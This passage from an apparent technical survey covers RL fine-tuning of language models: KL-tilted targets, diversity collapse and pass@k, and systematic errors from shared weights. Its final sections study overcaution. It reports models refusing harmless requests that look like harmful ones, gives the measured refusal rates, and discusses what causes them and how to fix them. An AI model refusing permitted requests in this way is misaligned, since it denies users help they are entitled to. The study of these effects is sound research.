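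The result applies even to samplers that can't calculate their own next-token probabilities, an ability that Lin and colleagues require. A sampler without hidden memory can imitate one with k hidden bits if it is roughly 2^k times as large, so a few hidden bits add little power. With n hidden bits, the sampler can store X before it prints f(X), which removes the difficulty.

This solution depends on the model choosing X before it writes f(X). When the prompt supplies f(X), hidden text written after the prompt can only help the model search for X. Similarly, a model that writes its own formula can choose a solution first and build the formula around it, but it has to solve any formula given in the prompt.

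A chain of thought written after the prompt is still useful. A transformer does a limited amount of computation per token, and intermediate steps let it run algorithms that need more. These steps also widen the range of distributions it can sample from. The probability of the visible answer becomes a sum over all possible chains, and Lin and colleagues note that this sum can take more than polynomial time to compute, even though sampling one chain and its answer is quick.

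The single-solution argument still applies when the network writes a chain of thought of polynomial length before answering, because the argument relies only on running the sampler and checking its answers. A chain long enough to try every assignment would succeed, but with 100 variables it would have to try about 10^30 of them.

### Simple conditions that are hard to enforce

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that even a condition as simple as a fixed text length can make a target hard to generate. Their model writes m random bits as an assignment for a given formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the text ends there. Otherwise, the model adds one filler token before ending. Every next-token probability is easy to compute.

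Conditioning this model on texts that end immediately after the m bits leaves only satisfying assignments. The normalizing constant is the probability of this condition, which equals the number of solutions divided by 2^m. Computing it exactly means counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Pachet and Roy also prove that finding the most likely text under an autoregressive model is NP-hard.

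Their model has the formula built in, but a fixed reference model given the formula in its prompt would behave the same way. A reward for responses of a certain length can then define a hard target, because the difficulty comes from the reference model's rule for when to stop. If the formula has many solutions, even a network dedicated to that one prompt may be unable to represent the target, and some of the shortfall would be an approximation gap.

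Other conditions are easy. A model can condition on a fixed opening by starting from it. Exact conditioning is also tractable for Markov models, where a bounded state summarizes everything in the past that affects the next token. If a bounded state also tracks the condition or reward, V depends only on the two states and the number of tokens left. Dynamic programming can fill a table of V from the last position backwards. With 1,000 combined states and 100 positions, the table has 100,000 entries, regardless of how many texts the model could write. Transformers have no such bounded summary in general, because each token can depend on the whole context.

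A distribution is also tractable if a program can quickly compute the total probability of all texts up to any point in dictionary order (*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, 2026). Texts with the same opening are neighbors in that order, so subtracting two totals gives the probability of an opening, and the ratio of two such probabilities gives the next-token probability without the long sum over continuations.

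### Simple rewards and complicated policies

The hardness theorems concern extreme cases, but a milder asymmetry between scoring and generating may affect ordinary training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this asymmetry to explain why training with a separate reward model often works better than training a policy directly on preference pairs. The advantage is puzzling because the reward model adds no information to the pairs it was trained on. The paper proves that, under idealized conditions, both methods have the same optimum if the policies and reward models can express the same rewards.

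One proposed explanation for why fitting a reward model first can help is the generation–verification gap, meaning that judging a response often takes a simpler function than writing a good one. The explanation assumes that networks need less data to learn simpler functions. Fitting a reward model first would then limit the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while direct training has to search among all policies.

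An experiment on summarization tested this by comparing two routes that both used DPO. The direct route trained the policy on the preference pairs. The other route trained a reward model on the same pairs, drew 25 responses per prompt from the current policy, and used the highest and lowest scoring ones as a new pair. The second route consistently had a higher win rate, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of preference data. When reward models were used to select the best of several sampled summaries, one much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

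Two further experiments used tasks meant to remove the gap in difficulty between judging and writing. In one, the task was to write a two-word summary, which requires almost no planning. Training with a reward model added about one percentage point at most. In the other, the reward counted how many words matched a reference summary in order. A function that computes this reward has to contain the reference summaries, and a policy with access to them could copy them. Training with a reward model gave no improvement on this task, although further direct training still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its maximum.

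These results fit the hypothesis but do not measure how complicated the policies are. A two-word summary also leaves less room for any method to improve. The most direct evidence comes from comparing two kinds of reward model built from the same starting network. One scored the complete response. The other had to express the score as a sum of token log-probabilities, as a policy does, and it predicted held-out preferences less accurately. Swamy and colleagues explain that next-token scores are soft Q-functions, which include the log-sum over future responses, so a network that learns them has to represent the consequences of the reward as well as the reward itself.

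Their gap also differs from the amortization gap because it concerns learning from limited data. They predict that it would vanish with enough preference pairs, whereas an amortization gap would remain even with unlimited data. In the three-way split, most of the loss they describe would belong to the optimization gap.

### Worst cases and ordinary prompts

The hardness theorems describe how the required computation grows as problems get longer. They do not give the length at which a network with 8 billion weights would start to fail, so they cannot be used to predict whether it would fail on formulas with 100 variables. Computational hardness is also separate from limits on logit rank, so measuring the rank of a model's outputs would not show whether the model would fail on these formulas.

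The theorems also do not show that typical prompts are hard. Lin and colleagues leave open whether their limits apply to most distributions with easily checked texts, and they connect the question to unsolved problems about the average difficulty of NP-complete problems. One-way functions and factoring make prompts hard on average, but only prompts built around a secret the model has to recover. Pachet and Roy likewise describe their results as worst-case, and note that language models often come close to satisfying a requested rhyme or meter.

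For many ordinary rewards, the start of a response also helps predict its final score. The first sentences of a reply often show whether it will be polite, so a network can learn to predict the score from them without considering every continuation. For such prompts, V may be easy to approximate even though no efficient method computes it for every possible reward.

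## Loss of diversity when the target is out of reach

When no setting of the model's weights produces the tilted target, training leads to a different distribution, which depends partly on the choice of divergence. Training with the reverse KL often yields a policy that is nearly always correct but no longer produces most of the target's correct responses.

### What the reverse KL trades away

Under a binary reward, the divergence from the target is

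KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − λ × (success rate of π) + log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every policy, so at λ = 100, one extra percentage point of success offsets one extra nat of divergence from the reference model. A policy can therefore do better by dropping most correct responses to avoid a few wrong ones.

Dymetman compares policies for a problem with five possible responses, three of them correct. As β goes to zero, the target gives the correct responses probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. A diverse policy keeps these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. A narrow policy puts 88% on one correct response and is wrong only 2% of the time. The total variation distance to the limiting target, which is the share of probability that would have to move to match it, is 0.07 for the diverse policy and 0.54 for the narrow one. The narrow policy is also 0.78 nats further from the reference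 model. It still has the lower reverse KL once λ exceeds about 16, because its five-point advantage in success rate then outweighs the 0.78 nats.

The target itself would beat both policies at any λ, so this preference matters only when the target is unavailable. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the difference on targets with several peaks, or modes. A single Gaussian trained with the reverse KL settled on one peak, while one trained with the forward KL spread out to cover them all. A more flexible distribution, with a separate probability for each outcome, recovered the whole target under either divergence. The reverse KL is therefore "mode-seeking" only when the class of distributions is too narrow to fit the target.

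### A policy that sees only the previous token

Dymetman's main experiment is small enough to compute every probability exactly. The vocabulary has three tokens (0, 1 and 2) and every response has three tokens, so there are 27 possible responses. A response is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine are correct. The reference model chooses each token with random, slightly uneven probabilities that depend on all earlier tokens, and it produces a correct response about 35% of the time.

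The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so it chooses the third token without access to the first. Suppose the middle token 2 sometimes follows a 0 and sometimes a 1. The third token has the same probabilities in both cases, so it can't always match the first. An always-correct bigram policy must therefore pair each middle token with a single first token, which limits it to three of the nine correct responses. For example, it can repeat the first token throughout.

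Dymetman started from the reference model's probabilities and adjusted the policy by exact gradient ascent on J for a range of values of λ:

| λ | Entropy (nats) | Most likely responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

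At λ = 5, 97% of the probability lies on the three repeated sequences, and from λ = 10 nearly all of it lies on one. The reference model conditioned on a correct response has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. As λ increases, the policy's total variation distance to that distribution first falls, because probability moves from wrong responses to correct ones, then rises and settles near 0.67. Another policy in the same bigram class can achieve a distance of about 0.37.

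The bigram policy closest to the conditioned reference model in forward KL succeeds only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model itself. Within this class, a policy cannot be both accurate and diverse, and a small β favors accuracy. The pattern held for eight random reference models. At λ = 50, the average success rate was 99.6% and the average distance was 0.70, compared with 0.36 for the closest bigram policies.

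Dymetman attributes the collapse to the restricted class, but the published figures suggest that this explains only part of it. Under the conditioned reference model, the three repeated sequences have a total probability of about 51%, with 000 alone at about 33%. A bigram policy can get arbitrarily close to sampling all three in their reference proportions. Its reverse KL from the target would then approach −log 0.51, or 0.67 nats, compared with 1.11 nats for a policy that always outputs 000. The three-sequence policy is therefore better at λ = 10 and above, but gradient ascent failed to find it. The approximation gap accounts for at most 0.67 nats of the final shortfall, and the optimization gap for the remaining 0.44 or more.

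### The same restriction from shared weights

The bigram experiment has a single distribution and no separate prompts, so it cannot show an amortization gap. A small change to the task creates one. The user now supplies the first token as the prompt, and the policy writes the other two. A response is correct if it ends with the prompt's token. The three prompts are equally common, and the reference model is uniform.

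As β goes to zero, each prompt's target spreads evenly over three correct responses, one for each middle token. A bigram policy with its own weights for the prompt 0 can match this target by ending every response with 0, so the approximation gap is zero. A shared bigram policy chooses the last token from the middle token alone, using the same rule for every prompt. To be correct on all three prompts, it has to give each one a different middle token. Each prompt then has only one response, and its reverse KL is log 3, or 1.10 nats, all of which is amortization gap.

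A transformer can attend to the prompt as it generates each token, so it does not have this exact limit. Limited capacity could have a similar effect if the network cannot identify which of several solution methods suits each problem. Using one method that works on most problems might then give a higher average reward than using several and applying some of them badly.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, provide some evidence that prompts interfere in this way. To first order, a training step on response y to prompt x changes the log-probability of response y′ to prompt x′ by

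η A(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′),

where η is the learning rate and A(x,y) is positive if y did better than expected. If the gradients point in opposing directions, reinforcing one correct solution makes another less likely. Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. As training continued, each update had a larger effect on problems outside its batch and increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions that the original model had produced. They also found that the models carried strategies from easily solved problems over to others.

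Gradients from different prompts can conflict at one point in training even if some other setting of the weights fits every prompt. In that case the loss of diversity would be an optimization gap, so interference does not prove that the best shared policy is narrow.

### Pass@k in language models

Most evidence of lost diversity in reasoning models comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. For a problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after training with automatically checked rewards, across several model families, model sizes and training algorithms. It concludes that training makes correct answers easier to sample but narrows the range of problems a model can solve at all.

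In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked this change while training a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

This decline in pass@k occurs when the policy almost stops giving correct responses to some problems. Suppose training raises the success rate on an easier problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on a harder one from 2% to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Losing variety among the correct answers to a single problem cannot cause the decline, because a policy that always gives the same correct answer has a pass@k of 100%. Dymetman's collapsed policy would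 score close to that.

A shared policy could trade losses on some prompts for gains on others because its objective averages over prompts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a matching pattern, that training helps on problems where the model's most common answer is already correct and hurts on problems where the model is only rarely correct. Nguyen and colleagues also found that stronger negative interference between two checkpoints was associated with a larger drop in pass@128 on four benchmarks.

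Networks of this kind can avoid the decline. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, adds teacher guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose above the starting level for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. These networks could therefore represent policies with better coverage than their starting policies, which is evidence against a strict capacity limit as the cause of the usual decline.

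### When the target itself is concentrated

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that perfect optimization would often produce a narrow policy anyway. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target at β = 0.001 makes the better one about 10^43 times as likely. If their rewards are equal, the target keeps their ratio under the reference model, so a rare correct response stays rare relative to a common correct one. In the revised paper, they conclude that the objective causes collapse regardless of the algorithm used to optimize it.

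The argument is strong for rewards on a fine scale, such as the scores of a learned preference model, where a policy that converges on one style of answer may be close to its target. But it does not explain falling pass@k under binary rewards. There, the tilt raises the probability of every correct response on every prompt, so the target's pass@k is at least as high as the reference model's for every k. The falling probabilities that Nguyen and colleagues measured for correct solutions are therefore departures from the target.

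An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also shows more collapse than we would expect from the target alone. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally when the format was correct. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model favored. The target would be this narrow only if the original model already almost never answered 2.

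The proposed remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target by giving good responses that are rare under the reference model enough extra reward to make all good responses equally likely. Many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 almost equally often, so the network could represent a mixed answer, and with only one prompt there was no amortization gap. The optimization therefore most likely caused any collapse beyond what the original target called for.

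MARA's advantage was less clear on open-ended chat prompts. With the usual KL penalty, it averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. This difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. A measure of diversity in meaning did not improve.

### Collapse on the way to a reachable target

Dymetman reports the same failure in a policy that could represent the target exactly because it conditioned on both previous tokens. Gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed at large λ. Starting from the solution for a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depended on the training path. Dymetman gives no figures for these runs.

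For example, suppose every response has its own logit, so that the class contains every distribution, and there is no KL penalty. A gradient step on the average reward raises the logit of each correct response in proportion to its current probability times the policy's failure rate. The logit of a correct response with a probability of 30% therefore rises three times as much as that of one with 10%, and the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing until the policy stops making errors. A KL penalty pulls this ratio back towards its reference value, but the pull is weak when β is small, and weaker still for responses that the policy has almost stopped producing.

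*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of diversity to maximizing average reward, and says the KL penalty can counteract it but needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which removes the advantage of outcomes that are already common.

Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation, that training continues to update on problems after the updates have stopped being useful. Training typically samples eight responses per problem. A single correct one suggests a success rate of 1/8, at which pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further updates on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but they continue to concentrate the policy. The estimated success rate can be somewhat too high, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% has an 8% chance of producing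 a correct response among the eight, and its pass@256 is only 92%. A direct test still supports the explanation. When Chen and colleagues updated only on problems with no correct responses among the eight, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. However, this selection also changes the mix of prompts and therefore the best shared policy, so the result does not rule out a contribution from sharing weights.

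*ARMOR* (2026) tracks both directions of KL divergence between the reference model and the policy. Under ordinary penalties, the forward KL from the reference model ended much higher than the reverse, which the paper interprets as a sign of dropped reasoning paths. A policy that matched the target exactly would show a similar imbalance. If the reference model succeeds half the time and λ = 10, the forward KL from the reference model to the target is 4.3 nats and the reverse is 0.7, because the target almost never gives the wrong answers that make up half of the reference model's output. Detecting whether the policy has dropped correct responses requires comparing it with the reference model on correct responses only.

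### Training with other divergences

If the reverse KL causes the loss of diversity, another divergence should preserve more of it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested this with Dymetman as a co-author. Their target is the reference model conditioned on being correct, p. They use α-divergences, a family that approaches the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. For a policy with success rate s, they prove that

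D_α(π,p) = (1 − s^α) / (α(1 − α)) + s^α D_α(π_c, p),

where π_c is the policy conditioned on being correct. The first term penalizes wrong responses, and the second penalizes a poor distribution among correct ones. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit unless s is 1, so minimizing the divergence becomes nearly the same as maximizing success. As α approaches 0, the first term approaches −log s, and the policy can accept some wrong responses in return for better coverage.

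In α-DPG, the reward for a sampled correct response increases with (p/π)^(1−α), up to a cap. At α = 0.25, this factor is about 5.6 for a correct response that the policy produces a tenth as often as the target does. At α = 0.999, it is close to 1 for all correct responses, so they receive nearly equal rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a theorem-proving model with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. They tested it on 200 others. The last column below gives the entropy of the lemmas that the generated proofs used, as a measure of variety:

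| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Lower values of α generally gave more varied proofs and better coverage but a lower pass@1. On the 200 test problems, the run at α = 0.25 solved 15 more at pass@256 than GRPO without a penalty, but only three more than GRPO with a strong penalty. The bonus for unlikely proofs performed about as well as α = 0.9. Changing the divergence is therefore one of several ways to trade pass@1 for coverage.

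The strongly penalized run also stayed far from its own target. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000, so the target would succeed more than 99% of the time on a problem that the starting model solves once in a hundred attempts. The trained policy averaged 60.7% success. It probably kept its diversity partly because it had moved only slightly towards the target.

Using the forward KL as the penalty differs from minimizing the forward KL to the target, because it changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty replaces the tilted target with βπ_ref/(Λ − r), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The new target can also be concentrated. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that penalties in either direction fail to prevent collapse onto a few strategies, and illustrates this by fitting a 24-parameter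 network to a target with several peaks.

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence combined with a restricted class of policies. If the target had been in that class and training had reached it, every value of α would have led to the same policy. The results in the table differ, so at least some runs missed the target, but the differences don't show whether the network or the training was responsible. Kruszewski and colleagues propose testing this in future work by starting at a low α and raising it gradually. If the class determines the outcome, the final policy should be as narrow as one trained at a high α throughout. If it is more diverse, the path of training matters, as it did when Dymetman started from a moderate λ.

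## Systematic errors across prompts

Sharing weights affects the diversity of responses to a single prompt. It also affects which prompts a policy answers badly and in which direction it errs, and these two effects depend heavily on the mix of training prompts.

### A common prompt and a rare one

In the earlier two-prompt example, the target logits for answer A were 2 and −1, and the best shared logit was their average. Suppose users now send the first prompt 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The best shared logit becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7, so the policy answers A with probability 0.846 on both prompts.

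| | Common prompt (90%) | Rare prompt (10%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability of A | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.820 |
| Best shared policy's probability of A | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Reverse KL of the reference model (nats) | 0.434 | 0.120 | 0.402 |
| Reverse KL of the best shared policy (nats) | 0.0055 | 0.728 | 0.078 |

Training removes about four-fifths of the average divergence but leaves the rare prompt six times as far from its target as before. That prompt accounts for 94% of the remaining shortfall.

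Making the second prompt rarer lowers the average divergence but raises that prompt's own divergence. When the two prompts are equally common, the average is 0.246 nats and the second prompt's divergence is 0.273. As the second prompt's frequency approaches zero, its divergence approaches 0.83 nats, while its contribution to the average vanishes.

### What sharing predicts

The regression condition for log-linear policies extends this example to many prompts. Take one shared feature φ, such as whether a response contains a caveat, and let θ_x be the weight that would be best for prompt x alone. If the reward on each prompt is linear in φ, the best shared weight is

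θ = Σ_x p_x v_x θ_x / Σ_x p_x v_x,

where p_x is the frequency of prompt x and v_x is the variance of φ among the policy's responses to it. Each prompt's error therefore points from its own best weight towards an average dominated by common prompts. Variance matters too. A prompt on which half the responses contain a caveat has about 25 times as much influence as an equally common prompt on which 1% do.

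This prediction assumes that the network has no further feature to mark the exceptions.

Training on one problem at a time is an extreme case of unequal frequency, since every other problem has a frequency of zero. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on a single problem raised its successes on that problem from 11 to 16 out of 16 attempts. Its successes on a family of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 to 23 out of 64. The damage was uneven, since the score on a broader development set fell only from 78.1 to 75.0.

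A second prediction is that errors on rare prompts are largest when those prompts resemble common ones but need different answers. Suppose the network in the two-prompt example gains a second feature that is 0.1 for answer A on the rare prompt and zero on the common one. Weights of 2 and −30 would then match both targets exactly, so the best shared policy has no gap. But in the first gradient step, the change in the shared weight raises the rare prompt's logit about 1,700 times as much as the change in the second weight lowers it. A short training run would leave both prompts with a logit near 1.7. The resulting error is an optimization gap, even though it would not arise if each prompt had its own weights.

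This assumes that the network represents the two prompts with nearly the same features. Similarity helps if both prompts need the same change, and prompts with no features in common should not affect each other. The evidence only partly supports this. *POPE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on hard problems, finds that adding an easy problem with a similar text embedding slightly speeds up learning on a hard one, as expected. But adding an unrelated easy problem stalls learning on the hard one, so text similarity may be a poor guide to how gradients interact.

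Changing the objective can have the same effect as changing the frequencies. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes training that maximizes pass@k, which weights some prompts more heavily than ordinary training does. In its toy example, the extra weight on prompts whose gradients conflict with the others raises pass@k but lowers pass@1.

The third prediction is that the shared policy will apply widely useful traits, such as length, tone, hedging and refusal, too broadly and make changes specific to one prompt too weakly. Suppose a caveat adds β to the reward on 95% of prompts and subtracts β on the other 5%. With equal variances, the best shared weight is 0.9, which is nearly right for most prompts but makes caveats more likely on the 5% where the target makes them less likely. Suppose also that each of 1,000 prompts needs a specific detail that requires its own feature.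 A network with room for only 100 more features would leave at least 900 of those details at their reference probabilities.

This assumes that the network has one feature for the trait on all prompts but no general feature for the details. A pretrained model may well have both. If it can already look up whatever fact is needed to answer a question, a single change that strengthens the lookup improves thousands of different answers.

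By the same equation, when the tilt is weak, the best shared policy has almost the same average amount of each trait as the separate targets, because excesses on some prompts offset shortages on others. Suppose response lengths under the reference model follow a bell curve with the same spread on every prompt. If the targets add 100 words on 80% of prompts and remove 100 on the rest, the best shared weight adds 60 words everywhere, which is also the targets' average change. A strong tilt can make these averages differ, as in the table, where the average probability of A is 0.846 instead of 0.820. Still, if responses are much too long on nearly every kind of prompt, sharing is a less likely cause than the reward or a training run that has not reached the best shared policy.

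### The mix of problems in human judgment

The closest test in people comes from Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman's *A theory of learning to infer* (2020), which develops the account of human judgment as a shared recognition model. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, describes the task. A wheel of fortune shows the prior probability of each of two urns, which contain different proportions of colored balls. Participants then see the color of a ball drawn from one of the urns and estimate the probability that it came from a particular urn.

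Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from the wheel by the odds from the ball, so each has a weight of one when the odds are written as logarithms. People gave them similar weights, both below one. Suppose the wheel and the ball each favor the first urn by 4 to 1. The correct odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Weights of one half would give 4 to 1, or 80%.

If limited capacity makes people adapt to common problems, someone who has mostly seen problems where the wheel was decisive should rely more on the wheel, even in a new problem where the ball is just as informative. The experiment tested this by giving different people problems from different distributions, then giving everyone the same test problems. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), a review that discusses the result, reports that people's answers to the test problems depended on the distribution they had been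 given.

This result matches the first prediction, since frequency affected answers to problems with one correct solution. But it doesn't prove that limited capacity was the reason. Participants who doubted the stated probabilities could reasonably have used earlier problems to judge how much to trust the wheel, which would also have changed their answers to the test problems.

### Experiments with known rewards

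Experiments on language models can rule out errors in a learned reward by using a hand-written rule instead. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a transformer with about 100,000 weights on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The model was small enough to calculate the probability of every possible two-digit answer. For each problem, their checker accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of accepted wrong answers constant.

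The tilt preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers, so the wrong answer should keep its original share of the accepted responses, which averaged about 13% in the starting model. After training without a KL penalty, the share averaged 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all of them had the same one. With the same wrong answer, the share ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs, with a median of 11%. At three times the learning rate, the share of a wrong answer accepted on every problem rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points, while the share of a wrong answer accepted on only one problem still fell in every run.

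To isolate the effect of sharing weights, Li and colleagues then gave each problem its own copy of the transformer, starting from the same weights. Each doubling of the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer raised that answer's share by 2.1 points with shared weights and by 0.2 points with separate copies. The 0.2-point rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on other problems too, while rejecting it makes the model less likely to do so. Each problem's influence depends on how often the model gives that answer there and how closely the gradients align. Whether the combined effect raises the answer's probability depends on how its acceptance rate compares with the overall pass rate. Because the pass rate rises during training, training can amplify an answer early on and suppress it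 later.

The regression gives a similar prediction for the best shared policy. Relative to the correct answer, the tilt lowers the logit of a rejected wrong answer by 1/β and leaves that of an accepted one unchanged. If one weight controls the same wrong answer on every problem, its best value is negative unless every problem accepts the answer. In a further experiment, where the starting model gave the same wrong answer about equally often on every problem, the shared policy suppressed it more than separate policies did at every acceptance rate below 100%, including 50%. When every problem accepts the answer, all the targets agree on it, so the best shared policy would not amplify it. The observed amplification depended on the learning rate and is better explained by the path of training.

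A KL penalty brought the policy back towards its target. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, raising β to 0.3 removed the suppression completely, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82% because missing the target had made the model more accurate.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found a similar spread in larger models. Each model received a Python function and had to either call it correct or call it buggy and give an input that exposed the bug. The reward was r for a valid counterexample and a smaller amount b for calling the program correct, whether or not it was. A correct program has no valid counterexample, so calling it buggy always received zero reward.

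The separate optimum for a correct program therefore favors the verdict "correct" at any value of r, yet raising r changed the verdicts on these programs. The expected reward for attempting a counterexample is r times the model's success rate. When this expected reward was twice b at the start of training, two models with 3 and 3.8 billion parameters called correct programs correct about as often after 100 steps as before training. When it was three times b, they did so only 45% and 52% of the time. Gradients measured before training had predicted that the spillover from buggy programs would start to dominate when the expected reward was about 2.2 times b.

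The reward can't explain this error, because on correct programs it always favored the right verdict. Early in training, the models also made the opposite error and began to call buggy programs correct, which is further evidence for sharing. Training on buggy programs alone removed this early error in the one run that tested it. However, each condition on the programming task used a single random seed, and with longer training the models might have learned to treat the two kinds of program differently. On a logic task, models rewarded for giving the unverified verdict still gave the right answer on at least 97.5% of problems where that verdict was correct.

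### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and many models then refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. *FalseReject* (2025) measured refusals by eight models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, on several sets of harmless prompts. The average rate ranged from 6% on one set to 41% on another.

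If the reward scores every helpful answer to a harmless prompt above every refusal, the tilted target refuses that prompt less often than the reference model does. If training increases refusals on the prompt, either the reward was wrong or the policy moved away from its target.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, provide evidence for reward error. Ordinary GRPO with safety rewards raised refusals of safe prompts in XSTest, a standard benchmark, from 0.4% to 25.6% on one 8-billion-parameter model but had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model. They then tested the causes in an improved version of the algorithm, which gave a 14.4% refusal rate on Qwen3-8B.

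A needless refusal can get the maximum score from a reward that measures only safety. Chen and colleagues changed the reward on harmless prompts to the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. This reduced refusals from 14.4% to 6.6%. Adding a KL penalty only on harmless prompts reduced them to 7.8% with the original reward and to 1.2% with the new one.

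The first comparison suggests that reward error caused about half of the refusals. Sharing could explain some of the rest, but so could incomplete training or remaining flaws in the reward. The KL penalty doesn't help distinguish these causes, because it pulls the policy back towards its earlier behavior whatever moved it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also focuses on the reward. For harmless prompts, it averages a preference score with a score from a judge that discourages refusal.

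The problem can also arise in supervised training, without any reward model. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Each model then refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. The gradients for these prompts closely resembled those for truly harmful prompts throughout training, so training the models to refuse harmful prompts affected both kinds.

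Lu and colleagues then added a stage before safety training that pushed the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt apart. On the OR-Bench benchmark, this raised the share of harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. Adding harmless look-alikes to the ordinary training data raised the share answered only to 53%. For Llama 3 8B, the added data made no difference on this benchmark, but separating the representations raised the share from 59% to 85%.

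These results support the prediction that the policy does worse on a rare prompt when the network represents it like a common one. They also show that the network could distinguish the two kinds much better than it did after ordinary training, so a strict limit on what the weights can represent did not cause all of the original error. Much of that error was a failure to generalize, because the basic training set contained no harmless look-alikes.

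Data imbalance, often offered as a separate explanation for systematic errors, acts partly through the amortization gap, because the mix of prompts affects an exactly optimized policy only if the prompts share weights. Imbalance can also do harm by leaving too few examples to learn from or by distorting the data used to train the reward model.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, show that the content of harmless examples matters more than their number. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts. For instance, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to access the cabinet legally. Safety training raised a Llama 3 model's refusal rate on these rewritten prompts from 4% to 71%, even though the training loss weighted harmless examples four times as heavily as harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues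 rephrased the prompts to be less similar to the originals, the refusal rate fell to 45%.

They then compared two sets of harmless training examples. Trained with about 22,000 general instructions, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of grade-school math problems. Trained with only 248 examples based on the rewritten harmful prompts, it refused 1%. The smaller set made the model modestly less safe, raising the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 1.4% to 8.0%. Too little harmless data near the harmful prompts, rather than too little overall, can explain the difference in refusals.

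### Excess length

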